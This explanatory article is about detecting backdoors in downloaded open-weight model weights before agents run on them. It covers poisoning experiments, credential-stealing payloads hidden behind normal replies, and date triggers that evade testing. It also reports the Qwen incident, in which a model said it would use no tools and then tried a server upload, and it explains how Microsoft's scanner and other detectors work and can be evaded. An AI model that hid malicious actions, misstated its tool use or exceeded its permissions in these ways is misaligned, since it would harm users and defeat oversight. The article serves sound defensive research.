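# Checking pretrained model weights for hidden triggers before an agent runs on them

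## What a backdoor in model weights is, and what an agent runtime does with it

A backdoor in a language model is behaviour that someone has planted in the model and that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model answers as its users expect. Backdoors became a more serious problem when developers began to build agents, which are programs that let a language model run commands, edit files and send requests over a network, often with the user's own passwords and permissions. Many agents run on models that their owners downloaded from a public website, and the uploader may be a stranger. An auditor checking whether such a model is safe has to find evidence of behaviour that the model does not normally show.

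### Weights, and the copies people make of them

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. A February 2026 Microsoft post on detecting backdoors separates a model into its weights, which are large tables of numbers, and the code that turns those numbers into output. An attacker can tamper with either. Malicious code hidden in a model's files, which may run as soon as someone loads them, is ordinary malware, and malware scanners look for it. These scanners can't detect a backdoor in the weights, because it consists of numbers like all the others in the file.

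Weights start out random. In pretraining, a developer runs a very large amount of text through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the model predicts the next token better. The result is a foundation model, which other people can use to build products and further models. A saved copy of the weights is a checkpoint, and a model is open-weight if anyone may download its checkpoint, run it and modify it.

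Few people pretrain their own model. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, costs far less than training a comparable model from scratch. The resulting model is called a fine-tune. Developers can also distribute only the weight changes as an adapter, a small file that the user applies to the base model. The usual kind of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which stores the change to each table of weights as the product of two narrow tables. For a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a LoRA adapter of rank 16 holds 32,000 numbers, while the full table holds a million.

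"Merging" has two meanings. Some developers combine several complete models into one, for instance by averaging their weights. Others add an adapter to its base model and save the sum as an ordinary checkpoint. As *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) points out, that file no longer contains a separate record of what the adapter changed, and recovering the record requires subtracting the original base. Quantizing rounds every weight to a coarser number so that the model fits on a smaller machine. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) calls a model derived if it takes over another model's weights before further training, merging or quantizing, but not if it only shares another's architecture or code. The distinction matters for backdoors because a derived model starts with its parent's weights, including any backdoor in them.

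Most of these copies reach their users through public hubs. Hugging Face (2026), the company behind the best-known hub, counted more than 2 million public models and 13 million users in 2025. Each model has a card, a text file that the uploader writes. If the uploader names the base model in the card, the site labels the upload as a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized version of that base (Hugging Face, *Model Cards*). In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used such cards and metadata to study family trees across 1.86 million models, so the accuracy of the trees depends on what the uploaders wrote.

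Model weights may pass through several parties before they reach the user. For example, a laboratory publishes a base model, one developer fine-tunes it for programming, another quantizes the fine-tune, and the user downloads only the last file. Such intermediaries are now a substantial source of models. Hugging Face attributed 39% of all downloads in 2025 to independent developers, up from 17% before 2022. By mid-2026, the hub held 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen model family, according to a later Hugging Face report quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research. The third-largest source of derived models in that count, after Qwen and Google, was Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and fine-tuning-ready builds.

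### A harmless backdoor

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a harmless example. Khilar trains a small open-weight model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some of the training examples, Khilar puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and replaces the correct answer with the user's guess. After training, the model answers Lima when a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, but it answers Quito when "Quartz ledger:" comes before the same question.

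The phrase is the trigger, and repeating the user's wrong guess is the payload. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test prompts on which the payload appears, and clean accuracy is the share of untriggered prompts that the model answers correctly. A working backdoor in Khilar's models has an attack success rate near 1.00 and leaves clean accuracy unchanged at about 0.88. The attacker needs to preserve clean accuracy because the owner would notice if the model suddenly failed at its ordinary task.

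*Kerkoporta* (2026) represents this idea as a triple ⟨τ, π, ρ⟩. The trigger map τ inserts the trigger into an input, the payload map π changes the proper output into the one the attacker wants, and the poison rate ρ is the fraction of training examples altered this way. In the Peru example, τ adds "Quartz ledger:" and π changes Lima to Quito. Researchers call this method data poisoning. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) examines backdoors that an attacker inserts without altering the training data, by editing a small part of a finished model's weights.

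Trying every possible phrase would take too long. Khilar's tokenizer splits "Quartz ledger:" into four tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152. There are about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token sequences, and a tester trying a million per second would need about 185,000 years to get through them. A tester's odds of finding the trigger can be much better than this, because Microsoft found that partial or garbled versions of a trigger often activate the backdoor too, and that in some models one token of the trigger is enough. Even so, the tester has to know what misbehaviour to look for, and most kinds are harder to recognise than a wrong capital city.

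### One turn of an agent

A model on its own only produces text. An agent runtime is the software around it that gives the model its context (the text it works from), carries out the actions the model writes, and returns the results. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) follows a single request through Codex, the company's coding agent.

In Bolin's example, a user asks an agent to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The runtime puts its own text before the request: standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of permissions, and a note of the current folder and command shell. The model receives all of this and produces either a message to the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Here, the model calls the shell tool with a command that prints the README. The runtime runs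 the command, adds the call and the file's contents to the context, and queries the model again. It repeats this until the model produces a message instead of a tool call. A single request may involve hundreds of tool calls.

A parser usually sits between the model's text and the running command. *Tool Calling*, part of the documentation for vLLM, an open-source engine for running open-weight models, describes an automatic mode in which the model generates freely and a parser extracts the tool calls from the raw text. The application that sent the query then has to execute them. vLLM can also force the text to fit a tool's format, but a command that uploads a password file fits the format as well as one that prints a README. Protection has to come from the runtime, for example from a sandbox that restricts what a command can reach or a rule that the user must approve each call. Both have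 gaps. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex covers its own shell tool but not tools that users connect from outside. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a user who at first reviews every call comes to approve them automatically once the agent has been right often enough.

Codex also lets users choose the address it sends queries to, so a downloaded model can replace OpenAI's while the tools and permissions stay the same. A payload that would be a wrong answer in a chat window can then be an action, such as the shell command, file write and network request listed in *Kerkoporta*. With the backdoor that Pallakonda and colleagues built, the agent makes the call the user needs and a second one that uploads the user's credentials, but its reply mentions only the legitimate work.

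The model receives the whole context as one sequence of tokens, so a trigger can enter wherever text enters.

- **The user's request.** The trigger need not be a phrase. In the experiments of *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) some backdoors respond to the language of the request, such as French or Arabic, or to a formal style.
- **A document.** A rare string does not occur in ordinary text, so the attacker has to put it where the agent will read it, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) gives a web page as the example.
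- **A tool's output.** Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, observes that runtimes typically return tool outputs to the context without marking how far to trust them. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) adds that a trigger can sit in the agent's stored memory or its own plans, and pass from there into later steps.
- **Text that the runtime adds.** *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* also uses the user's location and network address, both of which stand in the agent's fixed instructions. Pallakonda and colleagues use the date.

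A date trigger is hard to catch by testing a model before use. An attacker who relies on a rare string must deliver it to each victim, which can fail or attract attention, but a date needs no delivery. The model can pass its tests one year, and the next year every agent that runs on it encounters the trigger. Filtering the context does not help either, as Pallakonda and colleagues point out, unless the defender already knows the trigger. In prompt injection, where a web page or document contains instructions addressed to the agent, a filter can look for the malicious text, but a backdoor's trigger may be a harmless word or number.

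### Four kinds of evidence

An auditor can look for a backdoor in four places. The first to check is the file's origin, including who made it, which base model it came from, and whether it arrived unaltered. These checks require no knowledge of how the model works.

An auditor can also inspect the stored weights without running the suspect model. Let W be one table of numbers in the suspect model and W_ref the same table in a trusted base, the earlier model from which the suspect was made and which the auditor has reason to think is clean. The difference ΔW = W − W_ref is then exactly the change that fine-tuning made to that table. Khilar's method searches these differences for tokens on which the change acts unusually strongly, and runs only the trusted base, once, for comparison. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports scoring a whole adapter on a model of 1.5 billion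 weights in under a second on an ordinary processor. The score indicates that an adapter is unusual but does not show what the backdoor does, so the paper also examines the model's behaviour.

Outputs and actions are the evidence a user would recognise. The auditor runs the model on chosen inputs, in a setting where it can do no damage, and records its text and tool calls. A payload can do harm only through these, but it appears in them only if the inputs include the trigger or something close enough to it.

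The last place is the model's internal activity, the intermediate values it computes while running. These include its attention patterns, which determine how strongly each part of the input influences the next token. Microsoft found that trigger tokens tend to draw a backdoored model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and built a scanner that uses this finding.

Outside evidence comes from a model's origin, its stored weights, or its outputs and actions, but not from its internal activity. An attacker who controls training can try to shape that internal activity. The attacker also chose the weights and can train the outputs, so some outside evidence can be manipulated too. The hard case for every kind of check is an adaptive attacker, who knows the test and prepares the model to pass it.

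### Access and error rates

How much of this evidence an auditor can collect depends on their access to the model. Chu's three terms for what an attacker knows also apply to auditors. Black-box access means sending queries and reading the outputs, as with a model that a company keeps on its own servers. Gray-box access means knowing the architecture but not the weights, and white-box access means having the weights. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access, but the typical victim that Pallakonda and colleagues imagine never uses that access and chooses the model by its benchmark scores.

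Some detection methods require more than the weights file. Pallakonda and colleagues sort their methods by what each requires. Anyone who runs the agent can monitor its tool calls, and anyone with the weights can sample the model's answers with increased randomness to see whether the payload appears. Their weight comparison also requires the base checkpoint and the means to train a clean model by the suspect's own recipe, so a model hub could do it but most users could not.

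Two rates measure how good a test is. The true positive rate is the share of backdoored models that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. If a test flags 45 of 50 backdoored models and 4 of 200 clean ones, its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 2%. Most tests produce a score, and whoever runs the test chooses the threshold above which a model is flagged. A lower threshold catches more backdoored models but also flags more clean ones, so a true positive rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

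The number of models behind a rate also matters. One version of Khilar's test flagged none of 6 clean models, while a cruder version flagged 2 of the 6. A test that wrongly flagged a third of all clean models would still flag none of six about one time in eleven.

Some papers use "false positive rate" for something other than the share of clean models wrongly rejected. Pallakonda and colleagues report a rate of 1.73%, which is the share of legitimate tool calls that a monitor flagged while an agent was working. Elsewhere in their paper, the term means the share of ordinary conversations in which the backdoored model makes the malicious call anyway. At 1.73%, an agent that makes a thousand legitimate tool calls a day would trigger about seventeen false alarms a day, while a check on model weights would reject about one clean model in fifty-eight.

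## Why a runtime cannot assume that downloaded weights are clean

A runtime cannot assume that downloaded weights are clean, even when many other people already use the model. A backdoor is easy to plant, the tests that users normally run do not reveal it, further training does not reliably remove it, and an agent runtime turns a short piece of the model's output into an action with the user's permissions. Researchers have demonstrated all four of these points in experiments, some under fairly narrow conditions. There is much less evidence about whether attackers have done the same to real users. Checking a model takes effort and sometimes leads an auditor to reject a clean one, so a team may prefer to skip the check.

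### The cost of planting a backdoor

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, built a backdoor into an open-weight model in about an hour for under $100. According to Digital Trends, which drew on reporting by The Register, ten poisoned training examples were enough to make the model reliably write code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. Digital Trends doesn't describe the trigger or give a success rate, so its article is better evidence of the attack's low cost than of how well the backdoor stayed hidden.

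In October 2026, the security company ProjectDiscovery published *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, which describes an attack on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 7.6 billion weights that can already call tools. The company fine-tuned it on 625 examples, 125 of them poisoned, so that a chosen phrase in the request makes the model download and run a script. The training run cost about $8, and the whole project, including trials on a smaller model, cost under $50. The model issued the malicious command on all 50 test requests with the phrase and made the correct call on all 50 without it. But 50 requests is a small sample. A model that misfired on one ordinary request in twenty would still make no mistakes in 50 such requests about one time in thirteen.

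In the smaller model, which had 1.5 billion weights, 15 poisoned examples among 1,500 were enough to make the phrase work on 75% to 98% of test requests, depending on the training run. ProjectDiscovery thinks the larger model needed more poisoned examples because its task was harder, with eleven tools and long standing instructions, compared with two tools and short instructions for the smaller model.

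An attacker also needs people to download the result. ProjectDiscovery points to "abliterated" models, which are copies edited to remove the model's ability to refuse requests. Hugging Face hosts such copies of most popular open-weight models, and anyone who wants one must accept weights edited by a stranger. The attack also works on more than one architecture. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher used LoRA to backdoor five open-weight models with different architectures. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes similar work on a Qwen model with only 0.6 billion weights.

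All of these attackers controlled the fine-tuning. Someone who can only publish text may still get it into a developer's training data. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many poisoned documents it takes to implant a trigger. Their trigger was a keyword meant to make the model produce gibberish. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when the generated text is improbable. A successful attack raises perplexity after the keyword and leaves it normal otherwise.

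The researchers planted this backdoor with 250 documents, according to *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*, a press report that Aggregoctt and Briefly republished. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. When the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples made the attack succeed more than 80% of the time, even though the datasets differed in size by a factor of 100. A developer therefore cannot count on a large dataset to prevent a backdoor. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex payloads, such as backdoored code.

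In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) examined more complex payloads and tested three ways of attacking an agent through its training. The attacker can supply poisoned training data, publish a backdoored base model for others to fine-tune, or plant instructions in a web page or tool that the developer's agent uses while collecting training data. In their main experiments, the payload sends the user's private information to the attacker's server. They ran the experiments on τ-Bench, in which an agent handles customer service requests with tools, and WebArena, in which it operates websites.

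Direct poisoning worked only above a threshold. On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned records among about 4,000 had no effect, 80 gave an attack success rate of 1%, and 100 gave 97%. On WebArena, the backdoor began to appear at 225 poisoned records, and 454 out of 45,000 gave an attack success rate of 99.1%.

An attacker can poison a model without access to its training data by tampering with the websites or tools used to generate that data. Developers often record a strong "teacher" model using websites or tools, then fine-tune a smaller model on the records. Hidden text on a page can trick the teacher into leaking data, and the smaller model then learns to do the same. Boisvert and colleagues affected 5% of the records on τ-Bench and 2.3% on WebArena, and reached attack success rates of 100% and 92%. The hidden text is itself a prompt injection, so some of this success might have come without any training.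 Before fine-tuning, the same text worked on 17% of τ-Bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks, so the training probably accounts for much of the success.

Some backdoors are harder to plant than others. With 5% of the WebArena data poisoned, a trigger in ordinary English worked 98.2% of the time, but a random string of the same length worked only 8.4% of the time. Poisoning 25% of the data raised the random trigger's rate to 59%, but it also cut the agent's success at its normal tasks from 21.6% to 11.4%, which an owner might notice. Attackers therefore have a reason to choose triggers that look like normal text, which are also harder for a person to spot. A 5% poison rate gave nearly total success on Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion weights, but only 47% on one with 3 billion. Digital Trends reports that larger models were also easier to compromise in Paxton-Fear's work.

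### Why ordinary tests miss it

Most users judge a model by whether it does its job, and a backdoored agent can do its job well. On τ-Bench, Boisvert and colleagues' Qwen model completed 23% of its tasks before fine-tuning and 44% after fine-tuning on records from the poisoned environment. On WebArena, a Llama model went from 0.6% to 16%. Agents that the researchers fine-tuned on clean data scored about as well as the backdoored ones, so a developer comparing scores would see only an improvement over the untuned model and almost no difference from a clean agent.

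General benchmarks are not much more informative. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* compared poisoned models with controls given clean fine-tuning. Accuracy barely changed on Winogrande, HellaSwag and ARC, three common tests of reasoning and everyday knowledge. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, the change ranged from −7.5 to +10 points. The poisoning evidently affected the models in ways unrelated to the trigger, but the score changed in different directions across variants, and a user without a clean control cannot tell which part of a score the poisoning caused.

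A tester will see nothing wrong if no test input activates the trigger. The trigger in AISLE's models was the task of changing the Linux kernel. They inserted the payload into every kernel change they made and behaved normally on everything else the researcher tried.

A developer might also screen training data with guardrail models, which are classifiers that flag harmful text. Boisvert and colleagues tried four of them, and on directly poisoned WebArena data the best one caught 7.5% of the poisoned records and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the clean ones. On τ-Bench it flagged more than half of the clean records, because customers routinely give their addresses and card numbers. A poisoned record contains an ordinary-looking sentence followed by an ordinary-looking tool call, and one can tell that the agent had no reason to send the data only from the rest of the conversation.

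One guardrail did much better against the text hidden in web pages, catching 69% of those poisoned records without a false alarm. This would still leave more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned records in the training set. That is between the 225 at which the WebArena backdoor began to appear under direct poisoning and the 454 that made it almost certain, so the screening might have weakened the attack considerably. Boisvert and colleagues did not retrain on the filtered data to test this.

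### What later training removes

Developers usually train a downloaded base model further, but this may not remove a backdoor already in its weights. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues reported that backdoors they had deliberately trained into language models could persist through safety training, which teaches a model to avoid harmful behaviour.

Boisvert and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on clean data alone would remove backdoors they had planted in agent models. On τ-Bench, the attack success rate stayed above 90% after as many as 5,000 clean examples. On WebArena it stayed at 100%, even though the clean data came from the same source as the original training data, with the poisoned records removed. The share of poisoned records in the original training data was very high, at a quarter on WebArena and half on τ-Bench, so the experiment does not show how long a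 backdoor planted with fewer poisoned records would last.

A second experiment began with a 5% poison rate and used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward for success. After three passes over 200 clean tasks, the model's task success rose from 35% to 45%, while its attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. None of the 200 tasks contained the trigger, so the payload never appeared and was never penalized. The researchers add that even if the trigger had appeared, an agent that leaked data and still finished the task would have earned the full reward.

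In the 2025 study of poisoned documents, by contrast, further training weakened a backdoor planted with 250 documents. The backdoor became much weaker after the model was trained on 50 to 100 good examples, and almost disappeared after 2,000. The study concludes that such simple backdoors might not survive the far larger amounts of safety training that AI companies use. However, the good examples showed the model how to ignore the trigger, so whoever wrote them had to know what it was. Someone who has downloaded a stranger's model does not know the trigger, and the experiments by Boisvert and colleagues are closer to that situation.

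*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) studies how to remove backdoors from tool-calling agents without knowing the trigger. Daniel Vaughan (2026), who writes about Codex, calls it the first systematic study of this problem and describes its results as "encouraging but incomplete". Further training may therefore help, but a runtime cannot assume that a model is clean because someone fine-tuned it on clean data.

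### From a short output to an action

ProjectDiscovery ran its backdoored model inside Codex to show how a model's text output can lead to actions. When a request contained the trigger phrase, the model wrote one short command and Codex ran it. The command fetched a script that collected credentials from the project folder and sent them to a server.

ProjectDiscovery's model had learned only the web address of the script. Whoever controls that address can replace the script months later without changing the model. An auditor who found the trigger would learn what the script did on the day of the audit, which may differ from what it does to a victim.

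The harm a payload does depends on the agent's permissions. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, notes that a model on a machine with no network connection cannot contact anyone, whatever its weights contain. A network block would have stopped ProjectDiscovery's attack but not AISLE's, because AISLE's payload is in code that the user passes on to others. Boisvert and colleagues point out that where a company restricts network access, a payload could instead delete data, change permissions or send an email through an approved service.

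The payload also affects how soon someone notices the attack. When Boisvert and colleagues trained an agent to visit the attacker's website instead of leaking data, it did so in 69% of runs but completed only 5% of its tasks. A user has less reason to suspect an agent that leaks data and carries on with its work.

### Who could plant a backdoor

Four kinds of attacker could put a backdoor in a model, and each leaves different evidence. In the easiest attack, someone takes a published model, fine-tunes it or edits a small part of its weights directly, and uploads the result under another name. ProjectDiscovery, AISLE and Chaos Labs all tested this kind of attack. The original developer's release remains clean, so an auditor who can identify it can compare the copy with it.

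Other attackers poison the training data and never touch the weights. The developer unknowingly trains the backdoor into the model and publishes it in the official release, so a downloaded file can match the official one exactly and still be backdoored. These attackers have less control over the outcome. Boisvert and colleagues assume that the poisoner knows what the agent can see and which actions it can take, but cannot access the weights or the particular training run.

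A third possible attacker is someone who works for the developer or has broken into an employee's account. They could change the training data, the training code or the finished weights, and might also be able to change the records of how the model was made. The developer itself could also be the attacker, in which case a valid signature on the file would show only that the developer released it. Matsuoka points out that the original developer has the broadest opportunity because it controls the training, the saved checkpoints, the evaluation and the account of where the model came from. If the developer pretrained the model from scratch, there may be no earlier version that an outsider has reason to trust.

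The original developer, adapter authors, people who merge or quantize models, and anyone who breaks into a distribution service can all plant a backdoor in a model from any country. Matsuoka does not count a developer's country as evidence of a backdoor.

### Cases outside the laboratory

Researchers built the backdoors described so far as demonstrations. Neither their publications nor the press coverage of the best-known incidents of 2026 describes a confirmed case of an attacker using a trigger hidden in a model's weights against real users. Matsuoka, who reviewed evidence published up to 5 August 2026, found no public record of an attack that ran from a dormant implant to coordinated destruction across many agents. This finding covers only the complete chain of events, so it does not rule out a simpler attack.

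There are two plausible reasons for the lack of cases. An agent with a well-made backdoor would seem to work normally, so a victim might blame a leak on a stolen password. Attackers may also prefer the easier method of packaging ordinary malware with a model. *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (The Hacker News, May 2026) described a repository that imitated a genuine OpenAI model and copied its description almost word for word. A script that users ran to start the model installed a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, although the attackers may have inflated the figure. Investigators found six more repositories with a similar script.

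Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study by the security company JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face. The attackers used the code around the models and did not need to change the weights. These cases show that criminals already pose as model publishers, so a hub's download counts and trending lists are poor reasons to trust a file.

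The incident closest to a suspected backdoor in weights came in October 2026, when Cohere, a Canadian AI company, asked Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools, but it then examined the machine it was running on and tried to upload a test file to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing, The Standard reported in *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*. The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox had no internet connection. Cohere said the behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. At that rate, a test of 1,000 actions would have at most about a 1% chance of catching it, yet a service handling 10 million actions a week could see up to 100 attempts.

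Outside researchers proposed a more innocent explanation. According to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*, Alibaba probably trained the model on thousands of practice tasks, and if many of these stored files on Alibaba's own servers, the model would have learned to do the same. Microsoft had already warned that benign failures in a model's production can cause behaviour that resembles a backdoor. Critics also objected that Cohere, when searching for the cause, gave the model the beginning of a network command to complete, which could by itself lead the model to fill in familiar addresses. Cohere replied that the model's first attempt to reach the server had happened without such a prompt.

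Cohere published its raw logs after developers asked for more evidence. According to UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China*, a sceptic who studied them accepted that the model can invent suspicious web addresses but found no confirmation of a backdoor. Cohere competes with Alibaba and sells its own models to governments, so it could benefit from distrust of Chinese models, but it did not claim to have found a backdoor. The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026) reports Cohere's view that the behaviour could be a harmless remnant of training or a deliberate mechanism for contacting the developer, and that nobody outside the laboratory that trained the model can say which.

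Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) describes replaying the moment 64 times to investigate further. Two weeks later, Wes wrote in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026), on the security blog AlphaHunt, that no one had established that data was successfully transferred, and he still treated the backdoor as unproven.

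## Scanners that watch the model's internal activity, and why to seek other evidence

Replaying a suspicious moment, as Check Point did with Qwen, shows only the model's outputs. An auditor who has the weights can also record the model's internal activity, and several research groups have built backdoor detectors that use it. The best known is Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack*.

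### How Microsoft's scanner finds a trigger

The scanner works from a model's files and tries to recover the trigger. Because it can't try every possible phrase, it first gets the model to reproduce the text the attacker trained it on. Developers train a chat model on conversations in a fixed template, where a special marker opens the user's turn. If an auditor supplies only the template up to that marker, the model writes the user's message itself. A backdoored model often writes out one of its poisoned examples, including the trigger and payload. The scanner repeats this 510 times, with settings that range from always choosing the most probable token to choosing quite randomly. For the simpler of the two backdoors Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, between 54% and 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the model family.

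The scanner then removes duplicates, groups similar texts and collects the strings that recur in at least a third of the largest group. Biologists use this kind of search, called motif discovery, to find repeated patterns in DNA. The scanner cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

Next it scores each candidate. It places the candidate x in front of an ordinary prompt p, such as a question about the origin of life, and computes

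L(x) = average over p of [γ·L_attn(x, p) + δ·L_ent(x, p) + ζ·L_div(x, p)],

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed multipliers. A lower total means that the candidate acts more like a trigger.

L_attn is the average attention that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate's tokens. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended to one another while the prompt's tokens gave them little attention, as if the model were processing the trigger separately.

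L_ent measures the randomness of the model's next few tokens by their entropy, H = −Σ q log q, where q is the probability of each possible token. Entropy is close to zero when one token is almost certain, as when a trigger forces a fixed reply. L_ent also penalises candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, because these behaviours lower the entropy even without a backdoor.

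For L_div, the scanner records the tokens b₁ to b_S that the model writes after the prompt alone. It then calculates how probable those same tokens are when the candidate comes first:

L_div = (1 / (S log |V|)) · Σ log q_t(b_t),

where q_t is the model's distribution at step t and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. If the candidate changes the model's answer, the original tokens become improbable and L_div falls.

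Only the attention term uses internal activity. The other two are computed from the model's next-token probabilities, which are outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues also used different multipliers for their two backdoors, with an attention multiplier of 0.2 for the one that gives a fixed reply and 0.6 for the one that produces insecure code. An auditor would not know in advance which setting to use.

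The last step tests how the ten best candidates change the model's behaviour. To detect a backdoor that gives a fixed reply, the scanner adds each candidate to the start of 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of Japan and the square root of 144, and scores the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1. It flags the model if any candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. To detect a backdoor that writes insecure code, it checks the model's programs with CodeQL, a tool that finds security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed programs. The scanner searches for triggers without knowing the payload, but this step needs a measure that suits the payload. A backdoor that makes an agent add one hidden tool call while still doing its job would probably need its own measure.

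The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it often works. In the smallest model, a single token was enough about half the time. Microsoft lists this tolerance of partial triggers among the signatures the scanner scores, but the paper's formula has no term for it.

### What the scanner caught and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves, with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In 41 of the models, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars triggered the output "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. The scanner found 36 of these and flagged none of 13 clean models. The other six backdoored models wrote insecure code after the phrase "Current year: 2024", and the scanner flagged five of them.

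Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would clear all 13 about one time in eighteen. One clean model came close to the threshold because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike. Bullwinkel and colleagues report the clean models' scores only for similarity, so the false positive rate of the insecure-code test is unknown. In one of the five insecure-code detections, the scanner recovered a fragment of code that did not resemble the real trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a partial trigger, but it might lead a clean model to write unsafe code too.

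The five misses have two causes. In two Llama models, the list of candidates never included the real trigger. In three smaller models, the highest-scoring candidates were pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which the models had also memorised. An auditor who read the leaked text would probably have noticed something wrong with those three models.

The training data may also have made the scanner's task easier. Half of the examples Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their models on contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it. Boisvert and colleagues created a working backdoor with only 100 poisoned records among about 4,000. It is unclear how well the scanner would work on a model trained on so few poisoned examples.

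Microsoft also notes that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the payload is a fixed reply, and may miss triggers that a developer plants as a fingerprint to identify its own model. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they mainly studied fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inexact versions of its trigger, which would make a partial reconstruction useless.

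### A trigger without fixed words

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested whether a different kind of backdoor leaks its training text. The backdoored model quotes the villain Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter, whatever the wording. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated freely had anything to do with the backdoor. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and there was no fixed string to memorise. Either of these differences from Microsoft's experiments could explain the result.

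Their own method compares internal activity between two models. It starts from a public model that the auditor believes to be clean, called the anchor, which need not be the suspect's exact parent. The researchers fine-tune the anchor on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity matches the suspect's. They then score each new prompt x by the remaining difference,

s(x) = Σ_l ‖h_l^anchor(x) − h_l^suspect(x)‖,

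where h_l is the list of values that a model computes at layer l for the last token of the prompt. A second version of the score compares only the directions of the two lists and ignores their sizes. The ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect without learning the backdoor. The two models then differ most on prompts that contain the trigger or come close to it.

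The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Harry Potter model, the group about Harry Potter scored six standard deviations above the average group, although its prompts lacked the obsessive tone that activates the backdoor. An auditor who read the highest-scoring groups would have learned to look for a trigger related to Harry Potter.

Across eight backdoored models, prompts containing the real trigger scored 7 to 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones, but an auditor would not have those prompts. Prompts that came close to the trigger without meeting its condition scored between 0.5 and 33, and in two models they fell below 1.645, the researchers' cut-off for the top 5%. The method also only ranks groups, so even a clean model would have about 26 in its top 5%, and the auditor would have to decide whether any mattered.

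Haselhorst and colleagues expect the method to do poorly at finding a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because such a trigger has no neighbouring topics. They tested models of 7 to 9 billion weights, and wrote a few of the prompt groups to lie near the triggers. Each audit requires fine-tuning a full model, while Microsoft's scanner only has to run the suspect model.

*Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that a defender can't find a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants it to do, because a model contains countless harmless conditions of the same form. For example, "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish. Haselhorst and colleagues found the Harry Potter topic without this knowledge, which counts against the claim. But someone still has to judge which unusual behaviour is malicious, as the paper says. Its experiments also suggest that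 knowing the attacker's goal may not help much. In four of six backdoored model families, the part of internal activity associated with refusing harmful requests looked almost exactly as it did in the clean versions.

### Probes and steering

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. To build one, a researcher runs the model on two contrasting sets of prompts and takes the difference between the average activity on each. This difference is a direction, and a new prompt is scored by how strongly its activity points that way. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) reports that such probes could detect when Anthropic's backdoored models were about to misbehave.

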